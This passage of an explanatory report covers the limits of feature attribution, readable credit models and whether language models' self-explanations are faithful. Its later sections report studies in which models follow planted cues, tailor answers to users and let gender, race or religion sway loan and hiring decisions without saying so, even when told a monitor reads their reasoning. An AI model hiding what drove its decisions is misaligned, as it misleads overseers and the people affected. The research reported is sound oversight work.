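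A vendor's claim of "high faithfulness" therefore means little to a business until the vendor names the test and explains why it suits the purpose. The purpose may not determine every choice, however. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at a US bank had proposed for selecting the reasons in refusal notices. They found good grounds for one kind of baseline but no decisive argument about how to treat interactions.

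### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods also contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their day-to-day work. The figure doesn't show how large the disagreements were or how often they would have changed a decision.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) describe practitioners as having little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, when methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues hoped that researchers would develop measures to identify the reliable explanation in such cases. Measures of faithfulness are the obvious candidates, but they can also conflict, so a data scientist may still have to choose which measure to trust.

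Schwarzschild and colleagues propose training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. The developer can then adjust the amount of disagreement much like any other setting. The researchers take no position on whether the explanations have real value, and treat them as signals to use alongside other checks.

Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they are faithful to the model, because two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can agree and still mislead an applicant. SHAP and LIME gave different numbers for the refused loan, and both sets were correct, so disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong. The danger is greater for someone who sees only one explanation and never learns that another method would have named a different main reason.

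### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Some common uses of feature attributions face a mathematical obstacle that better software would not remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

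Suppose a lender wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score, and has only the attribution for income to go on. It needs a rule for turning the attribution into an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues judge such a rule by its sensitivity and specificity, which here are the chances of answering "lower" when that is true and of answering "raise" when that is true, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Their theorem is

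specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. If income is the model's only input, it therefore gets the whole difference. With an applicant's score of 70 and an average of 50, income gets 20 points, whether a little more income would raise or lower the score. The problem is harder to see with more inputs, but the attribution still depends partly on how the model treats people far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the applicant.

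People do draw conclusions that this theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But an input with a Shapley value of zero can still matter, as debt did in the loan example. A positive attribution also does not show that increasing the input would increase the output.

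The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the baseline includes cases outside that range. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and attributions describe them correctly. Sums of decision trees, which many lenders use, don't strictly meet it either, because their scores change in steps.

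Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical cases, since a worst-case guarantee does not describe them. They first used very simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. At the point they examined, and for a range of baselines, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real change in output with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction of a helpful change and at identifying inputs that made little difference. LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

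These experiments did not include the tree-based models common in lending, so SHAP may do better on those. The theorem also does not cover someone who knows more about the model than the attribution reveals. Even where the theorem applies, SHAP still divides the gap between a score and a baseline among the features, by construction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A lender that wonders whether a higher income would help an applicant can change the income and look at the new score. This takes more work than reading a chart of attributions, but it answers the question directly.

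### Why complex models are harder to explain

Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They conjecture that a model must be simple if useful post-hoc explanations exist for every decision it makes, and they prove a version of this for one definition of "useful".

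Under Günther and colleagues' definition, an explanation should narrow down what the model could be like. A faithful explanation may not do this. For example, a lender could tell an applicant, "The model refused you because it gave you a score of 70." This is perfectly faithful, since it comes straight from the model, but an applicant who already knows the score learns nothing from it.

The set of models F represents what the reader knows in advance, such as that the model is a decision tree. Once the reader sees a person's score, only the models in F that give that person that score remain possible. These form the set F_predict. Once the reader also sees the explanation, only the models that fit both the score and the explanation remain, and these form F_explain. An explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

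To measure complexity, they use a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity. Take n people at random, give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and see how well the best model in the set can match the labels:

R_n(F) = average of [ the largest value, over models f in F, of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A set of models that can behave in many different ways can match almost any labels, so its R_n is high. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict), so ruling out a few models is not enough if the rest could still behave in almost any way.

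| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: the slope of the score at the applicant's position | any differentiable function | slopes and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | the score cannot change faster than a fixed rate |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree has few levels |
| Anchor: a rule that covers the applicant and mostly gives the same decision | any decision tree | the tree has few levels |

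The proof for gradients starts with the model that best matches the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around the applicant, until its slope there fits the explanation. The model's scores for the other people in the sample stay the same, so it matches the labels as well as before, and the explanation has not reduced the complexity of the set. The same problem arises with models that follow a straight line almost exactly but have tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at the applicant's position then describes a wiggle rather than the overall trend.

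How much a counterfactual reveals about the model depends on how the software searches for it. If the software found the nearest applicant with a different decision, anyone even closer to the original applicant would have to get the same decision as the original applicant. But programs usually return some nearby applicant with a different decision, not necessarily the nearest, so the counterfactual doesn't guarantee what the model would decide for anyone else.

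Günther and colleagues conclude that current local post-hoc explanations are "meaningless" without a guarantee that the model is simple or the explanation stable. Their result concerns what one explanation reveals about the rest of the model, so "meaningless" is too strong for some purposes. If a lender correctly reports that an applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt, that is true of that exact case, even if it reveals nothing about £4,000 or £6,000. It would be useful to an applicant who could pay off exactly £5,000 and change nothing else, as long as the lender still used the same model.

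It also assumes that the model could be any function in a very large set. Trained models fit real data and may be much smoother than the worst functions in that set, but users rarely have evidence of this, and the explanation does not provide it. On the other hand, the definition of "informative" is easy to meet. Any reduction in complexity counts, however small, so an explanation can be informative and still be too weak to help anyone.

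According to the same mathematical results, a lender can help by disclosing limits on how complex its model is, or by showing that an explanation also holds for people similar to the applicant. Readers need a way to check this information, because a model's owner can make the model's explanations look harmless.

### Similar people, different explanations

People tend to assume that similar cases have similar explanations. Günther and colleagues (2026) tested this on heart-disease records, using SHAP to explain how much a patient's age contributed to the predicted risk. They looked at one patient and the 50 others whose data were closest. With a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, age raised the predicted risk for some patients and lowered it for others, even among people of almost the same age. A doctor could have learned very little about one patient from the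 explanation for a similar one.

A model built from shallower trees produced a tidier chart of the age attributions that was just as misleading. When the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, even though the attributions for age rose steadily from younger patients to older ones. A doctor looking at the chart would naturally think that ageing increased the predicted risk, because it could not show that the attributions for other inputs had also changed.

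SHAP's attributions can be stable only where the model's score is stable. They add up to the score minus the average score, so if each attribution varies only a little among similar people, the score must too. Günther and colleagues prove that attributions become informative once the provider also specifies a region in which they stay nearly constant, as long as the permitted variation is small enough.

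### Explanation Cards

This result is the basis for Explanation Cards, the form in which Günther and colleagues want providers to state the conditions on an explanation, along with any conclusions it doesn't support. The card behind their savings example uses German credit data from the days of the Deutschmark (DM) and contains four pieces of information:

- The system refused the loan because the applicant had no savings, and the applicant should save 100 DM before applying again.
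- The advice holds as long as the applicant's savings exceed 100 DM and they do not open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference.
- Changes in other circumstances, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same decision for the same reason, and the same advice.

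The card overcomes the mathematical objection to counterfactuals by describing a whole region of applicants who would be successful, instead of the one imaginary applicant in an ordinary counterfactual. This rules out every model that would refuse people in that region. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual covering a region is informative even if the reader knows only that the model is a continuous function with scores between 0 and 1. The theorem holds even for a tiny region, but the card gives the region's size, so the applicant can see whether the advice is practical.

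A stated region is also easier to check than a list of percentages. Anyone with access to the model can try applicants inside the region, and a single refusal would prove the card wrong. The conditions may also reveal something about the model. It seems odd that opening a checking account could lead to a loan refusal, and a validator might want to know why. In a second card, for a model that predicts income, the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but it holds only if the person's education stops at a master's. A doctorate might therefore bring back the low-income prediction.

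The card handles less well the problem that Günther and colleagues used to motivate it, in which an applicant ages while saving up. The age limit of 26.5 appears only in the description of similar applicants, so someone aged 26 who needs a year to save the money cannot tell whether the advice will still apply at 27. The warning about other circumstances covers this only in general terms, and the applicant has to guess which changes matter. The card also describes only the current model. If the lender retrains or replaces that model before the applicant returns, the stated region may no longer apply, and the card contains no promise about that.

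It is also unclear whether applicants would understand the card correctly. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, but they cite an earlier study that found people understood counterfactuals describing regions more easily than those describing single points.

They also designed a SHAP card for a doctor examining a prediction. To make it, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies each patient's age and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor should use the chart as a rough guide to the effect of age only if the band is narrow. One of their cards, for a random forest, has a band so wide that it amounts to a warning to ignore the chart. The warning is justified, but it leaves the doctor without an explanation. Because the band is estimated from 50 patients,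 it could also miss an unusual case.

A narrow band means that the model is nearly additive for this group of patients. The card therefore works where the model is simple, at least locally, as the 2025 conjecture suggests. Proving that a model is nearly additive can be hard. If each attribution has an unexplained variance of at most ε once its own input is known, Günther and colleagues guarantee an additive approximation with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that bound is 400ε.

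The loan card avoids this difficulty because its model is a single decision tree. Each path through the tree ends in a "leaf", where everyone gets the same score, and the conditions along the path define the region exactly. If the model were a sum of hundreds of trees, the lender could look for a region where each tree's result stays the same, but that region might be too small to help anyone. It could instead test many applicants from a larger region, which would provide evidence but no guarantee. So the loan card's guarantee is firmest for a single tree, which the lender could simply show to the applicant if it is small.

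## Would a simpler model remove the need for explanations?

If a lender can show an applicant the whole model, it doesn't need a second method to estimate how the model reached its decision. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for decisions that could seriously harm someone. The rules or curves of such a model serve as its explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the score.

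People usually accept a black box because they expect better predictions from it. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data tables whose columns have a clear meaning. She points out that the chart DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off in its 2016 call for proposals was not based on data. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but says she has not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk.

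Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS produced three rules based on age, sex and past offences that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A long form also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

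COMPAS also doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer deciding whether to override a refusal can likewise be unaware of what the model leaves out, but if the model is readable, the officer can look up which facts it uses.

She thinks accurate simple models should be common because limited data rarely singles out one best model. Many different models fit the data almost equally well, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the likelier it is to include a model that people can read. This is a reason to search for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular lender's data.

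### Scorecards, small trees and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. The lender in the earlier example refused only the applicant who had both high debt and a short credit history. If a scorecard gives one point for each of these problems and the lender refuses anyone with two points, the decisions are the same for all four kinds of applicant. The scorecard can't reproduce the lender's original scores exactly, because in those scores the effect of debt depends on credit history. That would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

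A small decision tree checks one condition at a time. Here it would check an applicant's debt and then, if the debt is high, their history. The results that led to a refusal would be the reason for it. Rudin also suggests lists of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, the lender needs to show an applicant only one that they met.

Software can choose the rules from data by looking for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

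share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search can be extremely slow, though it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

A generalised additive model replaces points with curves. For a loan, it has the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

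where p is the estimated chance of default, β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve for one input. Logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, gradient boosting learns the curves. The curve for debt might look like this, in steps:

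| Debt as a share of income | Under 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added | −0.5 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Suppose β₀ is −2 and the applicant's other inputs add nothing. Someone with debt at 30% of income has a 12% estimated chance of default, and someone at 50% has a 21% chance. This step of 0.7 in log-odds is the same for everyone, whatever their income or history, so the lender can see directly from the model how paying down debt would change the estimate. The lender still needs a baseline to identify the main reason for a decision.

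The fall in estimated risk above 60% is odd, since borrowing more makes a person look safer. Perhaps loan officers had accepted such heavily indebted people only if they had other strengths. A validator would notice the dip on the chart and could ask for a monotonic constraint, which prevents the estimated risk from falling as debt rises if nothing else changes. A similar constraint could prevent it from rising with income. Developers can also constrain a sum of hundreds of trees this way, but that rules out only one kind of surprise and leaves the model unreadable.

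*Compositional Function Networks* (2025) points out that additive models do badly when the effect of one input depends on another. A developer can add a few terms that each combine two inputs and show each term as a grid. The loan example needs only one such term, for debt and history. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a complex model to find which combinations matter, then puts them into an additive model that can replace the complex one.

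### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Most comparisons use a measure called AUC. For loans, it is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.919, while two popular gradient boosting programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, both had 0.917. However, 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM did particularly well on those. On the 24 real datasets, the EBM averaged about 0.908 and LightGBM about 0.909. The difference is tiny either way. The more compact readable models fell further behind, by 0.006 to 0.014 AUC.

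The evidence on lending is less favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, ranging from 1,000 to 532,428 cases. Some of the methods were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables, most of them artificial. The lender supplies its past loans and their outcomes along with the new applications, and the model makes predictions without further training. TabPFN-3, one of the newest of these models, came first.

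| Average AUC | Logistic regression | CatBoost (gradient boosting) | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Samples of 750 loans (9 datasets) | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Only 0.25% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset. Logistic regression nearly matched CatBoost, a gradient boosting model, on small samples and overtook it when defaults were very rare. A lender with a new or unusual product may therefore lose little by choosing logistic regression over gradient boosting. TabPFN-3 is harder to interpret than either, because its predictions depend both on the lender's data and on what it learned from other data.

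Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM or any other additive model with curves, which would have been the strongest readable competitor. The closest evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted default on FICO's data just as well as black boxes, and an additive model she helped build won a prize. This evidence comes from only one dataset, and Rudin had a stake in the result.

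Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) used a score from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of error. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for XGBoost, and 0.476 on another, against 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on the second dataset, so much of logistic regression's shortfall there came from fitting straight lines. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking of readable methods across 79 classification datasets. A lender therefore has to try several on its own data, and some of the sparsest take much longer to train.

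The quality of the datasets is another reason for caution. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51 for their benchmark, rejecting others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. On those 51, the best results came from combining different models, which are even harder to understand together than a single model.

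Rudin's more basic objection is that these contests hold the data fixed. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, her team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark can't measure that benefit, though it might not be large for a bank that has been cleaning its loan data for decades.

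The performance gap between additive models and gradient boosting can therefore fairly be called a myth on many tabular datasets, but in lending, plain logistic regression does perform worse on average than more complex models.

### The cost of a small gap

In addition to AUC, Baesens and colleagues report precision (the share of people flagged as defaulters who did default) and recall (the share of defaulters who were flagged). These figures allow a rough calculation of what a seemingly negligible AUC difference of 0.035 would mean for 10,000 applicants, assuming 2,200 default, close to the average rate in the study.

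| | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 1,426 | 1,441 | 1,484 |
| Good borrowers refused | 2,361 | 1,828 | 1,741 |

With logistic regression, the lender would wrongly refuse 533 more people and accept 15 more defaulters than with CatBoost. If a repaid loan earns £500 and a default costs £5,000, the simpler model would cost the lender about £340,000. The people wrongly refused would also lose out, and a clear explanation is unlikely to make up for not getting the loan.

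These numbers give only a sense of scale, because they apply averages from very different portfolios to one imaginary lender, and the researchers chose a cut-off that balanced precision against recall instead of maximising profit. If the number of wrong refusals shrinks roughly in line with the AUC gap, the 0.001 gap between LightGBM and the EBM on real data would mean a difference of about 15 people in 10,000. Few lenders could reliably detect a difference that small.

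Better ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender that used TabPFN-3's raw estimates to decide how much money to set aside for losses would set aside too little, though it could adjust the estimates first.

### Text and images

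Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, agree that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, but consider it often a severe limitation to use only such models. They are plainly right about text and images, because a scorecard assigns points to individual facts, and one pixel or one word means little by itself.

Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow species, and add up the similarities. She reports that they are about as accurate as the neural networks they are based on. A person can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes the similarity, so the model is only partly readable. No small set of rules can do the job of a language model that answers customers or drafts contracts.

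### A readable model can still be a bad one

One of the earliest scorecards was prejudiced even though anyone could read it. The sociologist Ernest Burgess designed it in 1928 to predict who would violate parole, and it gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well".

That prejudice was visible on the card, but proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait, are harder to see. A lender's model might leave out ethnicity but include postcode, and the points given for postcode wouldn't show how closely it follows ethnicity. The lender would need data on the ethnic groups themselves to find out. Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, which seems right, since a validator can see that postcode is included and ask why. But the validator can't tell from the model whether the lender's records are wrong, or whether past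 loan officers treated some applicants unfairly.

Correlated inputs can make the weights misleading even in a linear model. Suppose a lender records each applicant's card balance in January and in February, and the two are nearly always equal. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6 then give almost identical risk scores. Someone reading the third version would conclude that a high February balance makes a person safer. Each version accurately describes its own calculation, but the applicant can't learn from any of them how balances affect the chance of default.

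Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most sensible version without losing accuracy. It also lets a lender choose the version whose reasons sound best in a refusal letter. The difficulty grows with the number of columns, and one credit dataset in the 2026 benchmark has 2,986. People could read an additive model with that many curves one curve at a time, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind.

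### Where the argument succeeds

Rudin's case is strongest when a business makes the same serious decision many times from a few dozen named facts, as in consumer lending, insurance pricing and the screening of job applications on form data. The business must also be able to see the model, because even a simple model is a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin suspects that secrecy is the only reason COMPAS is a black box.

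In these cases, organisations should have to justify using a black box. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less strictly, making organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A lender could adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a law, by fitting an additive model to the same data and counting how many good borrowers each model would refuse. If the counts are close, the lender has little reason to keep the black box. If the additive model would still refuse many more good borrowers after the lender adds a few interaction terms, insisting on an interpretable model would harm the applicants it was supposed to protect.

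A complex model can also be useful without making any decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that one option set out by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors is to use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune more traditional models. An insurer could set prices with the traditional model and look into the cases where the complex one disagrees.

The argument for simpler models is weak where mistakes do little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. Similarly, a shop that sometimes recommends the wrong shoes doesn't need to switch to a simple scorecard.

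When the evidence arrives as documents such as payslips, a business can sometimes use a language model to extract an applicant's income and employer, and then use a scorecard to make the decision. Nobody could see how the language model found the income, but an employee could check the figure against the payslip.

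## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

A lender could also let a language model make the whole decision and then ask it why it refused an applicant. The model would answer within seconds, in English that a customer could read without training. Such an answer is a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an output. It needs no extra software, but it may have little to do with what caused the refusal.

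### Why a fluent reason need not be the cause

A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, like any other text. When a lender asks why the model refused a loan application, the model receives the application, the refusal and the question, and produces text that is likely to follow them. It has no log of its reasons to consult. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue from this that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. A model that refused someone because of their postcode may still cite debt, because refusals are usually explained that way. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

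A language model's explanations of its own decisions can misrepresent how it made them, but that doesn't mean most do. When a model refuses a loan and then explains why, it uses the same parameters and the same application for both. Whatever produced the refusal could therefore influence the explanation too, and only experiments can show how often it does.

A model's explanation can affect its decision only if the model writes it before the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, can do this because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025. On a hard task, the model may need to write out its working to reach the answer, so the chain of thought is part of the computation. On an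 easy task, the model may already have settled on the answer, and the text is a justification. Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. A loan officer's arithmetic might show how they calculated an applicant's debt ratio, but not why they considered 45% alarming for this applicant and acceptable for the last one.

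Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to studies in which asking models for an explanation made their predictions less accurate. If a lender tests a model without asking for reasons and then asks for them in live use, the test results may no longer apply.

### Cue tests

Most research on the faithfulness of self-explanations uses cue tests. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

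Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models also frequently used a hint without mentioning it.

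Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 difficult science questions that it already got right at least half the time, so it had little need for a hint. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a block of data attached to the question.

The main measure is the rate at which a model follows a cue to a wrong answer without mentioning the cue, minus the rate at which it picks the same answer when there is no cue. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer on 5 of 100 questions without a cue and on 45 with one. If its reasoning mentions the cue in 15 of those 45 cases, it leaves the cue out in the other 30, so the measure is 30% minus 5%, or 25 percentage points.

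All eleven models had a positive result, from 3 points for two open models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. A model that rarely follows cues will have a low figure even if it never mentions them, so these figures are not rates of non-disclosure. Following cues often and failing to mention them didn't go together. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple cue most often but was about average at mentioning it, while GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often and was the least likely to mention it.

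Dhoot and colleagues also used cues that the model had to work out. One gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to option C. Most models rarely followed such cues without showing the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but nearly always wrote out the working. This supports Emmons and colleagues' view that reasoning becomes more revealing when the model needs it to get the answer. However, the experiment can't show whether a model failed to decode a cue or was less inclined to follow it after writing it out.

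The result is less reassuring for a lender than for someone worried about an AI system planning a complicated attack. A name, a postcode or an awkward phrase resembles the simple cue because it can influence a decision without any calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues looked for the origin of the problem in OLMo 3, whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often wrote that its own calculation disagreed with the planted answer and that it would go with the planted one. When it followed the cue, it failed to acknowledge doing so in 43% of cases, after correction for chance. The next stage trained it to prefer some responses over others, and the figure rose to 57%. The model followed the cue less often, but it was more likely to construct an argument that led to the planted answer. The study covered only one model family,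 so other developers' training may have different effects.

### Influences from emails and other documents

Cue tests usually place the cue in the user's message, but a business's agent may also read emails, chat messages and notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared these sources on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The prompts asked about disputed issues, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's views. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email thread, from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's results.

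Gema and colleagues applied a stricter standard than most cue tests. Models had to state in their reasoning that they were tailoring their answers to the user, and mentioning the user's views was not enough. All 15 models met this standard less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also met it less often when they had to infer the user's views.

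A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely tailors its answers, so Gema and colleagues combined the two:

share of answers tailored without disclosure = F × (1 − D)

F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and D is the share of those answers whose reasoning discloses the tailoring. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, then 30% of all answers follow it without disclosure. On every model, the share of answers with undisclosed tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool.

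Instructions didn't reliably fix this when Gema and colleagues tested them. They told the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The difference in undisclosed tailoring between evidence from a tool and evidence in the user's message narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

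Gema and colleagues also had another language model read the transcripts and score how much each answer had been tailored. Its scores had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02, so most of the evidence of tailoring was already in the answer.

These rates depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as disclosure. A second judge found more disclosure than the first for every model, though its ratings confirmed the main comparisons. The questions were also about opinions, and a model may adapt an opinion to the user more readily than a credit decision.

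### Unmentioned factors in hiring and lending

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions that businesses make. Seven models from 2025 decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to university. The hiring task used 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description, the loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications, and the admissions task used 1,500 synthetic applications.

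A language model first suggested factors that might influence the decisions. For each factor, the software wrote two versions of every application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and recorded both decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing it as a reason.

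Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both, an insurmountable concern in the first case and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the second. It never gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 loans.

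| Decision | Unmentioned factor | Favoured group | Models affected | Difference in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Gender | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Job interview | Race, mostly signalled by name | Black candidates | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Job interview | Spanish | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loan | Gender | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Command of English | Proficient speakers | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
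| Loan | Tone of the application | Formal writers | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Loan | Race or ethnicity | Minority applicants | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| University place | Gender | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University place | Race or ethnicity | Minority applicants | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave users to judge whether a factor is legitimate. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing, but that would be hard if the applicant never learned that tone mattered. The direction of the shifts also needs careful interpretation. For instance, female-coded names may carry associations with particular occupations, and all the job descriptions were for software engineering. Karvonen and Marks had already found similar effects with the same CVs, and their study of the models' internal representations supports the view that race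 and gender caused them.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to have 40 secret biases and 40 that it should state openly. The software found 34 of the secret biases and did not wrongly report any of the open ones.

The method generously counts a model as citing an applicant's ethnicity if it writes that ethnicity is irrelevant, even if ethnicity changed the decision. This may have helped Grok 4.1 Fast, which often commented on demographic details and had no unmentioned biases in university admissions. In lending, it sometimes called such details irrelevant to the financial assessment. A false denial should concern a validator more than silence, but this method would filter out false denials along with honest admissions.

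### Explanations that help to predict decisions

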